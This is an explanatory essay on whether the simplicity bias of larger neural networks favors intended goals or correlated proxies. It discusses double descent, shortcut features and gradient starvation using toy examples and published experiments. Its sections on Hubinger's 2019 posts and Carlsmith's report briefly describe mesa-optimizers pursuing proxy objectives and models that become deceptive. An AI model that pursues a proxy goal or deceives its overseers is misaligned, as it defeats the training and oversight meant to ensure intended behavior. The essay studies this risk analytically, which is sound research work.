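# Whether the simplicity bias of larger neural networks favors intended goals or correlated proxies

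## Two rules that fit the same training data, and what makes one simpler

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning method to settle on simple solutions when many solutions fit its training data equally well. It matters for AI safety because a neural network can often fit its training data either by learning what its designers wanted or by learning something else that gives the same answers throughout training but different ones later. Some people think that larger networks and longer training select simpler, more general solutions, and infer that scale will favor what the designers wanted. A very small example shows the gap in that inference.

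A neural network computes its output from its input using a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers with an algorithm, almost always some form of gradient descent, that repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the correct ones on a collection of examples and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. No programmer writes the rule that the finished network follows. Generalization is how well the network does on inputs outside the training examples. Those inputs may resemble the training data, or they may be out of distribution, meaning they come from systematically different situations.

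The *intended goal* is the rule or objective the designers wanted the system to learn. A *proxy* is a different one that agrees with the intended goal on all or most of the training data. A network that has learned a proxy appears to have learned the intended goal until it meets situations where the two differ, as has happened with some agents trained to play video games. In classification, researchers usually speak of features. The *core feature* determines the label, while a *shortcut feature* is easier to learn but only correlates with the label.

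### A four-bit example

Suppose each input is a string of four bits, which gives 16 possible inputs. The intended rule is to answer with the majority value of the first three bits, and the proxy is to answer with the fourth bit. The training data contains only the eight inputs on which the two rules agree. Four of these have the answer 0 (0000, 0010, 0100, 1000) and four have the answer 1 (0111, 1011, 1101, 1111). On the other eight inputs, such as 1100 or 0011, the rules give opposite answers, so a network that has learned the proxy will get all eight wrong.

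There are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to assign an answer of 0 or 1 to each of the 16 inputs. The training data fix eight of the answers and leave eight free, so 2^8 = 256 rules fit perfectly. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general count as k^(n−m), where n is the number of possible inputs, k the number of possible answers and m the number of inputs seen. The remaining rules split evenly at each unseen input, here 128 for 0 and 128 for 1, so a majority vote among them would favor neither answer.

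A million more examples drawn from the same eight inputs would rule out none of the 256 rules. A single example from outside those eight, such as 1100 with the answer 1, would rule out half of them, including the fourth-bit rule. Without such an example, the choice among the rules depends entirely on the *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads a learning method to one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well. The network's architecture, the starting values of its weights and the training algorithm all contribute to this bias. An *overparameterized* network has enough parameters to fit the training data exactly in many different ways, so much depends on its inductive bias.

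Ebtekar and colleagues show that a designer who tries to learn the right bias from past problems also needs a bias to start from. Inferring from old tasks what the next task will look like is itself a learning problem, so the same count applies. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes a more optimistic argument, that real-world problems share a good deal of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it. Both can be right, because a bias that works well across most problems may still lead to the wrong rule in a particular one.

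For comparison, another of the 256 rules is a *lookup table*, which stores the eight training answers and returns 0 for every other input. It fits the training data perfectly and gets four of the eight unseen inputs right, because the correct answer for those four happens to be 0.

### Five ways to measure simplicity

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to specify a rule in a given language. Its best-known form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. No procedure can compute this in general, so researchers use stand-ins. For rules on bits, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) uses the number of connectives in the shortest logical formula. If formulas can contain AND, OR and NOT, but only the ANDs and ORs are counted, the fourth-bit rule needs no connectives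 and the majority rule needs four: (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND (x1 OR x2)).

The lookup table takes 40 bits to write out row by row, but a formula with five connectives can replace it, because the table returns 1 exactly when the majority and the fourth bit are both 1. A rule's description length is the length of its shortest description, whatever form the rule takes inside the network. For rules that fit the data imperfectly, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) also counts the bits needed to describe the data once the rule is known.

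*Weight norm* is the overall size of the parameters, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Training often reduces it through weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. The smallest possible network is a single unit that multiplies each bit (−1 or +1) by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the norm but not the outputs, so a fair comparison has to require that the sum always be at least 1 away from zero. Under that requirement, the fourth-bit rule needs a single weight of 1, for a norm of 1, and the majority rule needs three such weights, for a norm of √3, about 1.73.

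*Smoothness* is how little the output changes when the input changes slightly. For bits, a natural measure is average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For the fourth-bit rule, that number is 1 on every input. For the majority rule, it is 0 when the first three bits are unanimous and 2 when they are split, which averages to 1.5. The lookup table averages 1.25.

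*Speed of learning* ranks rules by how soon training finds them. If the single unit starts with all its weights at zero, the first step of gradient descent gives the fourth bit twice the weight of each other bit, because the fourth bit matches the answer on all eight training inputs and each of the others matches it on six. Under the usual logistic loss, the ratio then rises toward 3 to 1 without reaching it.

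The unit therefore learns neither rule. It follows the fourth bit unless the first three bits all have the opposite value, and it gets two of the eight unseen inputs right. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that simpler mappings were learned faster in most of the settings tested, but that switching the optimizer from plain gradient descent to Adam reversed this pattern in one image network.

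The last measure of simplicity is the *share of parameter settings* that implement a rule. Many settings of the weights produce the same behavior, and some behaviors have far more settings than others. If we draw each of the single unit's four weights at random, evenly between −1 and 1, we get the fourth-bit rule once in 48 draws on average and the majority rule once in 64. Mingard and colleagues ran a similar experiment on small networks with seven input bits, using 100 million random draws. The probability of a rule varied over many orders of magnitude, and the upper limit on that probability fell as the rule became harder to compress. If training behaves roughly like random sampling among the settings that fit the training data, it will favor rules with a large share.

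| | Fourth bit (proxy) | Majority of first three (intended) | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the eight unseen inputs | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Connectives in the shortest formula | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Smallest weight norm, single unit | 1 | 1.73 | unit cannot express it |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Share of weight settings, single unit | 1 in 48 | 1 in 64 | none |

### Where the measures disagree

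In the table, the majority rule has a shorter formula than the lookup table but a higher average sensitivity, so the two measures of simplicity rank these rules in opposite orders. The ranking of the hybrid that gradient descent finds also depends on the measure. The single unit reaches it before any other rule, but random draws produce it only once in 192, a quarter as often as the fourth-bit rule.

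These margins are narrow, but smoothness and description length can differ widely. A comment on Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Inductive biases stick around* gives two examples. A random walk is smooth in the sense that it never jumps far, but describing it takes a long list of steps. A tall square wave makes large jumps but takes only one line to describe. The commenter complained that people in machine learning use "simple" to mean sometimes smoothness and sometimes short description length, without arguing that the two go together.

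Another problem with description length is that it depends on the language. Parity, the rule that outputs 1 when an odd number of the four bits are 1, takes three connectives in a language that includes XOR ("exactly one of these two"), one fewer than the majority rule. It takes fifteen if the language has only AND, OR and NOT. Parity's average sensitivity is 4, the highest possible, because flipping any bit of any input changes the output.

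To predict what a network will learn, description length has to be measured in a language close to the network's own operations. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) measures program length in RASP-L, a small language whose operations mirror what a transformer (the architecture behind language models) can do in one pass. Parity takes only a simple loop in an ordinary programming language, but RASP-L has no loops, and parity has no short program in it. Transformers trained on parity did no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than those in training. When the researchers had the model write down the running parity as it went, along with markers for position, each step became a short RASP-L program, and most runs handled inputs of length 50 perfectly after training on lengths up to about 35.

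The usual reply is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a fixed amount of extra code, so the choice of language only adds a constant. Carlsmith, in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, doubts that this resolves the problem, since it is unclear when such constants matter. They clearly matter in the four-bit case, because every quantity in the table is smaller than the code needed to translate one programming language into another. Ebtekar and colleagues point out a worse problem, which is that any preference can be described as a preference for short descriptions if we choose a code that gives the favored rules the shortest names. Carlsmith calls the resulting notion "trivial simplicity". The claim that training favors simple rules is then circular, because "simple" just means favored by training.

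Some results connect these measures. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that in looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and so can run any program, the smallest weight norm that computes a function depends closely on the length K of the shortest program for it. In suitable units, the norm approaches K divided by its logarithm as K grows. This result concerns the best possible weights and doesn't show whether training finds them. The paper also could not extend the link to the share of parameter settings. If weights are drawn independently at random, then as looped networks get wider, either almost none have a small norm or almost none produce any output.

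In trained networks, different measures of simplicity can have opposite relationships to generalization. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an image classifier under 27 configurations and compared each network's simplicity with its generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. Networks whose output varied more smoothly between data points had smaller gaps, but networks with smaller weight norms, which can also be treated as a sign of simplicity, had larger ones.

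*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes, however, that the common complexity measures correlate well with one another for rules on bits. That seems right for typical rules, and it fits the table, where the fourth bit is simplest on every measure. But a correlation across thousands of rules is weak evidence about which of two fairly simple rules a network will learn.

### Two questions to keep apart

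The experiment closest to the four-bit example is in Abbe, Bengio and colleagues' *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023). They trained small transformers on 15-bit inputs, with a target built from the pairwise products of three of the bits. They left out every input on which the product of all three was −1, so on the remaining inputs the product of any two of these bits equaled the third. The transformers learned the single bits and gave the products almost no weight.

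The authors attribute this to a preference for rules of low degree, where degree is the largest number of bits multiplied together when the rule is written as a polynomial. The majority of three bits has degree 3 and a single bit has degree 1, so in the four-bit example the same preference favors the proxy. But the preference was weaker in other architectures, and Zhou and colleagues constructed a case where lowest degree predicts the wrong behavior for transformers and RASP-L length predicts the right one.

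If the designers had instead wanted the fourth bit, the majority of the first three would be the proxy. The eight training inputs, their answers, the network and its inductive bias would all stay the same. But a preference for the simpler rule, which produced a failure in the first case, would now produce what the designers wanted. Strengthening that preference would make the first case worse and the second better.

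So the claim that scale favors the intended goal depends on two separate questions. The first is whether larger networks and longer training strengthen the preference for simple solutions, by some stated measure. Experiments can address this question about learning methods without considering goals. The second is whether the intended goal is simpler than the proxies that fit the same data, by the measure that training favors. The answer can vary by task, and evidence on the first question doesn't settle it. Carlsmith first asks whether gradient descent selects for any non-trivial kind of simplicity, then which kinds of goal such selection would favor.

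## 2018–2019: the case that larger networks find simpler solutions

According to older statistics textbooks, a network with far more parameters than training examples should generalize badly. As models grow, test error should first fall, because they can capture more of the real patterns in the data, and then rise, because they also fit noise in the training examples, such as wrong labels.

Large neural networks did not behave like this. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks memorized the random labels in not much more time than they needed to learn the true ones. With the true labels, the same kind of network did well on new photographs, even without weight decay or the other usual precautions against overfitting. So although these networks could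 memorize the training labels, on real data they mostly learned patterns that also applied to new photographs.

Counting the possible rules, as in the four-bit example, shows how strange this is. If a network with seven input bits trains on half of the 128 possible inputs, 2^64 rules (about 2 × 10^19) fit the training data perfectly, and almost none of them do well on the other half.

### Random parameters mostly give simple rules

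Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that the preference for simple rules exists before any training. Like Mingard and colleagues a year later, they drew random parameters for a small network with seven input bits. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units and could express almost all of the 2^128 possible rules. They counted how often each rule came up in up to ten billion draws.

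A rule's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, and the curve puts the most common rule at about one draw in 89. If all rules were equally likely, a repeat would be extremely improbable. Extended to all the rules, the curve covers 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the parameters from a different distribution had very little effect on the curve.

The common rules were all simple. The researchers measured this by how well a standard compression method (Lempel-Ziv) shortens the list of a rule's 128 answers. The pattern fits a bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of description length:

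P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability of drawing rule f, K(f) is its estimated complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the rule. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on P(f), so ten extra bits lower it about a thousandfold.

The bound applies to many procedures that turn inputs into outputs. Here the inputs are parameter settings and the outputs are rules. The procedure must be nonlinear, be simple to describe compared with its outputs, and have many more inputs than outputs. It also must not mostly produce outputs that look random but have a short description, like the digits of π. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions, though they call the last one the least understood. The theory gives the form that any bias will take but doesn't prove that one exists. The evidence that networks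 have a bias comes from the sampling.

Training also differs from random sampling. To connect the two, the authors assumed that gradient descent samples roughly evenly from the parameter settings with zero training error. They tested this on the small network by comparing how often training found each rule with how often random sampling should produce it. The two agreed closely, with some scatter. But plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the usual version, which uses small random batches of data) failed to reach zero error on this task, so they used two variants instead. The authors say the assumption needs much more work.

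Another weakness of this early work was that nobody could turn the bias down to see whether generalization suffered. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, a 2025 paper by a group that included two of the same authors, found a way to do it. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple rules in networks built from tanh units, which squash their output into a range between −1 and 1. It makes almost no difference in networks built from the more common ReLU units.

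The researchers trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1, the networks did much worse on simple target rules. Both versions did badly on very complex target rules.

The strength of the bias matters so much because complex rules far outnumber simple ones. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each rule falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a rule at any level of complexity. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), rules of complexity 100 would together be about 500 times as likely as rules of complexity 10. The weakly biased network gave the simplest rules about 10^25 times the average probability, but that was still too little to offset the number of complex ones.

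The 2025 paper bears on the intended goal because the rule its strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the target. Greater size did not help much. Results for a small network closely matched calculations for an infinitely wide one, so the authors conclude that width is unimportant for the basic question of why networks generalize, though it may matter for finer differences in performance. In their image experiments, adding layers to tanh networks made generalization worse.

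Valle Pérez and colleagues had likewise predicted that once a network can express every rule, more parameters would barely change its bias toward simple rules. This work is good evidence that neural networks have such a bias, but it gives no reason to think that the bias is stronger in larger networks.

### Double descent

The argument for an effect of size came from a different set of experiments. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues used the term "double descent" for a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as models grow. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) showed that the pattern also occurs in modern networks.

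Their main experiment used ResNet18, a standard image network, in a range of widths up to the usual one. They replaced 15% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random wrong ones and trained each network for 4,000 passes through the data (epochs). The narrowest networks could not fit the training data, and widening them at first reduced test error. Test error then rose to a peak near the width at which the networks could just fit every label, including the wrong ones. Beyond that width it fell again, although training error was already close to zero.

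The wrong labels made the peak much larger. Without label noise, ResNets on CIFAR-10 showed only a plateau near the point of exact fit. There was still a peak for ResNets on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, and for transformers on translation. The authors regard label noise as a stand-in for anything that makes the data hard for the model to capture.

The informal explanation in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) is that a network just large enough to fit its training data exactly has effectively only one way to do so. Fitting even a few wrong labels ruins that solution's overall shape. A much larger network has many exact fits, and SGD finds one that fits the wrong labels while still doing well elsewhere. A blog version of the paper illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 1,000, which, when fitted by gradient descent, passes through every training point and still stays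 quite close to the true curve.

Longer training can have the same effect as greater width. With 20% of the labels wrong, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell, rose as the network came close to fitting the training set, and then fell again. A medium-sized network, which could only just fit the data by the end, did best if training stopped early. The smallest networks never reached the point of exact fit, and kept improving throughout. (Grokking, first reported in 2022, is a more abrupt kind of late improvement.)

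To cover both cases, Nakkiran and colleagues define the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. Wider networks and longer training both raise it. The authors hypothesize that raising this complexity reduces test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may increase test error when the two are close. More data can even hurt, by moving a network back toward the peak in test error. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. They admit that the hypothesis is loose, because they have no principled way to decide which values count as close.

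### Hubinger's inference

In December 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote two posts on what this implied. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019) explains the experiments, and *Inductive biases stick around* draws the conclusion about size. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Among networks with zero training error on the same data, larger ones have lower test error.
2. The training data cannot account for the difference, because all of these networks fit it perfectly. The difference must come from inductive bias.
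3. The inductive bias of SGD is approximately a preference for simplicity.
4. So among networks with zero training error on the same data, the larger ones are simpler.

Although a larger network has more parameters, Hubinger suggests that it might be simpler in the sense of having lower Kolmogorov complexity, if we could ignore the noise in its weights and count only its "essential complexity". Hubinger gives no way to measure this. The claim also applies only to networks that have fit their training data, and Hubinger accepts that before that point larger networks may well be more complex.

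Belkin and colleagues, quoted in the first post, argue that a larger class of models contains more candidates that fit the data, so the simplest of these can be simpler. A toy case illustrates this for weight norm. Suppose a linear model must output 1 on a single training example whose features all equal 1. With one feature, the weight has to be 1. With 100 features, the smallest-norm solution gives each a weight of 0.01, for a total norm of 0.1. The larger model's solution is simpler by this measure, but its output depends on 100 features instead of one, which few people would call a simpler rule.

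Neither post claims that larger networks will therefore learn the intended goal. Hubinger wrote the second post to convince people who thought that simplicity would stop mattering as models and datasets grew. Hubinger cared about this because a simplicity bias might produce *mesa-optimizers*, trained networks that themselves search for actions that serve some internal objective, and that objective could be a proxy. The first post warns that "simplicity and speed penalties will favor simpler, faster proxies", where speed means needing little computation. It adds that such biases could also encourage deceptive models, a concern Hubinger discussed at greater length in 2022.

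So the hopeful reading of double descent also assumes that the intended goal is the simplest solution that fits the training data, and the person who first drew this inference suspected that it is not.

### How well the inference holds up

One commenter on the second post objected that double descent appears only when training continues far longer than necessary. The commenter argued that in practice people stop training when performance on held-out data stops improving, and that larger models then do better throughout, with no peak in test error. Nakkiran and colleagues largely agree about the peak, since many of the double descent effects they report vanish with ideal early stopping, but they found at least one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100 without label noise. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same research, also limits the claim to training without early stopping or regularization.

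This weakens the argument more than its conclusion. With early stopping, larger networks still do better, but they no longer all have zero training error. The improvement may therefore come partly from fitting the data better, so step 2 fails. The commenter guessed that better fit and better inductive bias both contribute smoothly at every size.

The same problem arises for language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how they improve with size. They also question whether parameter count is a good measure of complexity. Another commenter noted that Hubinger's claim holds the dataset fixed. With more data and the same network, inductive bias should matter less. Hubinger confirmed that his firm claim was about a fixed dataset, but maintained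 that larger models also tend to be better at finding simple solutions in general.

Step 3 has a different weakness because it confuses smoothness with short description, as described earlier. The commenter who complained about this also observed that penalizing large weights makes a network smoother without shortening its description, and that rounding the weights does the reverse. Hubinger's case for mesa-optimizers relies on SGD favoring short descriptions, so it loses its support if SGD actually favors smoothness. Showing that smooth functions and mesa-optimizers are both compressible would not restore that support, because the two groups might still have no members in common. A further comment pointed out that a search procedure is short as a program because it loops. A basic network uses each weight once per pass, so it needs separate weights for each round of the loop.

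The wrong labels also complicate the claim that wider networks are simpler. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. With 15% of the labels replaced at random, specifying which ones are wrong and what replaced them takes about 54,000 bits. Any network that fits all the labels has to contain that information, whatever its width. If the wider networks are simpler, they must be simpler in how they behave apart from those memorized errors. Their lower test error is consistent with this but doesn't show which measure of simplicity has improved.

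Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, defends a conclusion close to Hubinger's, using different evidence. After training and compression, larger models can take less memory to store than smaller ones. They also have fewer "effective parameters", meaning directions in which a change to the weights noticeably affects the error. Larger language models also tend to generate sequences of lower Kolmogorov complexity.

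Wilson argues that as parameters increase, solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights take up a growing share of the available space, and that these solutions are usually more compressible. This would explain double descent without a special theory of neural networks or a special bias in SGD. Wilson reproduces double descent in a linear model and cites experiments in which gradient descent on the whole dataset at once did nearly as well as SGD. In other experiments, researchers drew random parameters until the training error was low, and those networks generalized competitively.

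This supports the conclusion but replaces step 3, because the bias comes mainly from the space of parameters and much less from SGD. Wilson agrees with Valle Pérez and colleagues about this but not about size, since in 2018 they expected extra parameters to make little difference. The disagreement may be partly due to measuring different things. Valle Pérez and colleagues counted how often random parameters give each rule on seven bits, whereas Wilson's evidence is about trained networks and uses several measures. Wilson acknowledges that rescaling the weights can alter one of these measures, tolerance to weight changes. Another describes the text a model produces instead of the rule inside it. Wilson also says it is still unclear why larger models compress better. Size seems likely to strengthen some kind of simplicity bias in trained networks, but double descent alone is weak evidence for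 this.

### Why test error cannot tell the goal from the proxy

Even if the whole inference is right, it is about solutions that do well on test data, which in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training data. A proxy that agrees with the intended goal across that distribution gets the same test score as the goal.

In the four-bit example, the majority of the first three bits agrees with the fourth bit on eight inputs. Suppose a network is trained on six of them and tested on the other two, 0010 and 1101. A lookup table that returns 0 for any input it hasn't stored gets one of the two right, while the majority rule and the fourth-bit rule each get both right. If a wider network moved from the lookup table to either rule, its test error would drop from 50% to zero. An experimenter who saw that drop would know that the network had stopped memorizing, but not which rule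 it had learned.

Random sampling normally removes bad proxies. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* gives the probability that a rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits all m random training examples as (1 − ε)^m. The fourth-bit rule is wrong on half of the 16 inputs, so it would fit eight random draws with probability 1/256. But the training data in the example is not a random sample of all 16 inputs, so the formula does not apply and the fourth-bit rule is certain to fit. The seven-bit experiments tested networks on a random half of all possible inputs, so their good results are a poor guide to cases where a whole class of inputs is missing from the training data.

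The mathematical guarantees have the same limitation. For a rule that takes K bits to describe, a bound that Wilson presents says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and the new data comes from the same distribution. Suppose that n is 50,000, δ is 0.05, and two rules both fit the training data perfectly. If the intended rule takes 1,000 bits, the bound guarantees an error of at most 8.3%. If a proxy takes 500 bits, the guarantee for the proxy is 5.9%. The theory gives the better guarantee to the proxy, and it is correct to do so, because nothing in it refers to inputs from anywhere else.

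*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* goes further and treats simplicity as a warning sign. It argues that hard problems such as vision are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so a very simple model that does well on one, even on held-out data, is probably relying on a shortcut that will fail when conditions change. This argument wouldn't apply where the intended rule is the simplest one.

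## 2020: networks that use the easier feature and ignore the harder one

Six months after Hubinger's posts, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues ran a test that the double descent experiments had not included. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), they trained networks on data in which an easy feature and a harder one both predicted the label, then broke the correlation between the two to see which one the networks had learned.

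They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of cuts needed to separate the classes using that feature alone. A *linear* feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut is enough. A *5-slab* feature is a number whose range divides into five bands that alternate between the classes, so it needs four cuts. A 7-slab feature needs six. One dataset had one linear feature and forty-nine 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own.

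An image version placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class always showed a 0 above a car, and the other always showed a 1 above a truck. The digit is far easier to learn, but the photographs alone were enough for GoogLeNet, a standard image network, to reach 95.4% accuracy.

To measure how much a network relies on a feature, the researchers replaced that feature in each test example with the same feature from a randomly chosen example and left everything else unchanged. The network's performance should fall to chance if it relies only on that feature and stay the same if it doesn't use the feature at all. They scored the networks on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

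Scrambling the simple feature lowered every network's score to between 0.49 and 0.52, while scrambling all the complex features at once left every score at 1.00. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the synthetic data, and for four standard image networks on the digits and photographs. A wider network given 249 complex features still used only the simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of synthetic examples learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy, so the networks had not ignored those features for lack of capacity or data.

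Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive. In another dataset, the linear feature carried no information for 10% of the examples, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time. A rule based on any one of the 7-slab features could still be right every time. Fully connected networks trained on this data got 94% to 95% of test examples right, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers scrambled the linear feature. An extensive search over training settings did not help.

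These networks got 98% to almost 100% of their training examples right, so they must have memorized many of the labels that the linear feature could not determine. With 40,000 training examples, there are about 4,000 such labels, and storing them takes up to 4,000 bits, while a single 7-slab rule needs far fewer. The networks therefore relied on the feature with the fewest cuts even though it led to a longer description of the training data. This matters for the 2026 theory that uses bit counts to predict when a learner stops using a shortcut.

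Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, including overparameterized ones. The data had one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. Training put a large weight on the linear coordinate and left the weight on the 3-slab coordinate close to its random starting value.

### How the easy feature starves the harder one

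The usual explanation is *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed the idea into a theory of strong and weak features.

The effect comes from the loss function. Let m be the network's output in favor of the correct answer, so that m is negative when the network is wrong. Under the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), the strength with which an example pushes on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). Training then goes as follows:

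1. At the start m is about 0, so every example pushes with strength 0.5 toward any feature that would help.
2. The weights for the easy feature grow fastest, because small changes to them improve the output on many examples at once.
3. As they grow, m rises on all the examples that the easy feature gets right. By the time m reaches 5, each of these examples pushes with a strength of only 0.0067, about 75 times less than at the start.
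4. The harder feature depends on the same examples for its signal, so its signal also shrinks about 75-fold, although the network has barely begun to learn it.

Formally, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens for two overlapping features of unequal strength, in a simplified setting where a very wide network behaves like a linear function of its parameters.

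They also gave an example with two curved clusters of points. When no straight line could separate the clusters, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap, the network learned a nearly straight boundary that used only one coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not bring back the curve. This is a problem for the idea that longer training leads to better solutions, because the network had already found a solution with almost no loss.

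A thought experiment in the same paper is closer to the question of goals. Suppose a network trains on a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. It can reach zero training error by learning chess or by learning to read the arrows. The paper argues that learning to read the arrows is harmful only because, once the network has done so, nothing pushes it to learn chess as well. The paper adds that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature also holds in the test data, because it stops the network from fitting weaker features that are mostly noise.

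If this explanation is right, keeping m from growing too large should help the network learn the harder feature too. The researchers tested this by penalizing large outputs instead of large weights. They trained networks to tell blond hair from dark hair on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training data, so gender was a useful shortcut. Accuracy on the worst group was 40% with ordinary training and 83% with the new penalty, although the researchers had tuned the penalty's settings separately for each class.

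Some shortcut experiments provide less evidence about simplicity bias. In the paper's test with colored digits, color matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a rule based on the digit's shape could match at most 75% of them. Ordinary training produced a network that relied on color and got only 24% right when the researchers reversed the correlation. But color was the better predictor during training, so even a learner with no preference for simple features would have used it.

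### Representing a feature without relying on it

Scrambling a feature shows whether it affects a network's answers, but a network can represent a feature internally without relying on it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this often happens.

One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In one version, every training image showed a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. When tested on birds with the wrong background, a network trained on this version got only 38% right in the group it did worst on. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network got 94% right, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The network had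 therefore learned to tell the birds apart, but misleading backgrounds often changed its answer.

This network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so it may have had useful bird features before it saw Waterbirds. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed an easy digit, and the bottom half showed either a harder digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. When the two halves were perfectly correlated, the networks got 0% of the worst group right.

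The researchers then replaced each network's last layer with a new one, fitted to the features the earlier layers computed, using examples in which the two halves were unrelated. The new layer could recover the harder digits and the clothing with high accuracy, but not the vehicles. When the original correlation was 99% or 95% instead of 100%, it could recover all three almost as well as if the shortcut had been absent.

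Kirichenko and colleagues say that this adds to the 2020 findings without contradicting them. In the earlier experiment with the less predictive linear feature, Shah and colleagues measured only which features the networks relied on, so those networks may have represented some of the complex features without using them.

Retraining the last layer is also an effective repair. On the standard version of Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird 95% of the time, it raised worst-group accuracy from 75% to 93%. Average accuracy fell from 98% to 94%, because that average gives most weight to images where the background helps.

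*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with a method that minimizes the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% and the worst-group method scored 90.6%. After the last layer was retrained, they scored 91.1% and 90%. The worst-group method had mostly changed how the last layer weighted the features, and had done little to improve the features themselves. The choice of pretraining affected their quality much more.

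Reliance on a perfectly correlated feature is harder to correct. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, paired one digit with photographs of cars and cats and another with photographs of trucks and dogs, so the digit could distinguish a car from a truck but not a car from a cat. When the pairings no longer held, the network got the exact class right only 49% of the time. Retraining the last layer raised this to just 68%, compared with 88% for a network trained without digits. The first network could still tell vehicles from animals 97% of the time. As gradient starvation predicts, it had learned from the photographs the distinction it couldn't get from the digits.

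Longer training can make the harder feature more difficult to recover. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, paired each of ten digits with its own class of photograph and tested at intervals how well a new last layer could recover the photograph's class. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, against roughly 90% for a network trained on photographs alone. Between the 64th and 256th passes through the data, accuracy fell by about 8 points. The information about the photograph had become fainter but was still present, since fitting the new layer without a penalty on large weights removed the drop but required much larger weights.

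### How a shortcut slows the core feature, and why it stays

The sharp difference between a correlation of 99% and one of 100% follows from a calculation in Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label on a fraction λ of the examples, and the network has learned to trust it to exactly that degree. The examples where the shortcut is right now push with strength 1 − λ, and those where it is wrong push with strength λ. Weighted by how common they are, these add up to 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 if there were no shortcut. The core feature's gradient therefore shrinks to a fraction

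4λ(1 − λ)

of its original size. This is 36% when λ is 0.9, 4% when λ is 0.99, and zero when λ is 1. A few exceptions are enough to keep some signal alive, although learning may be slow.

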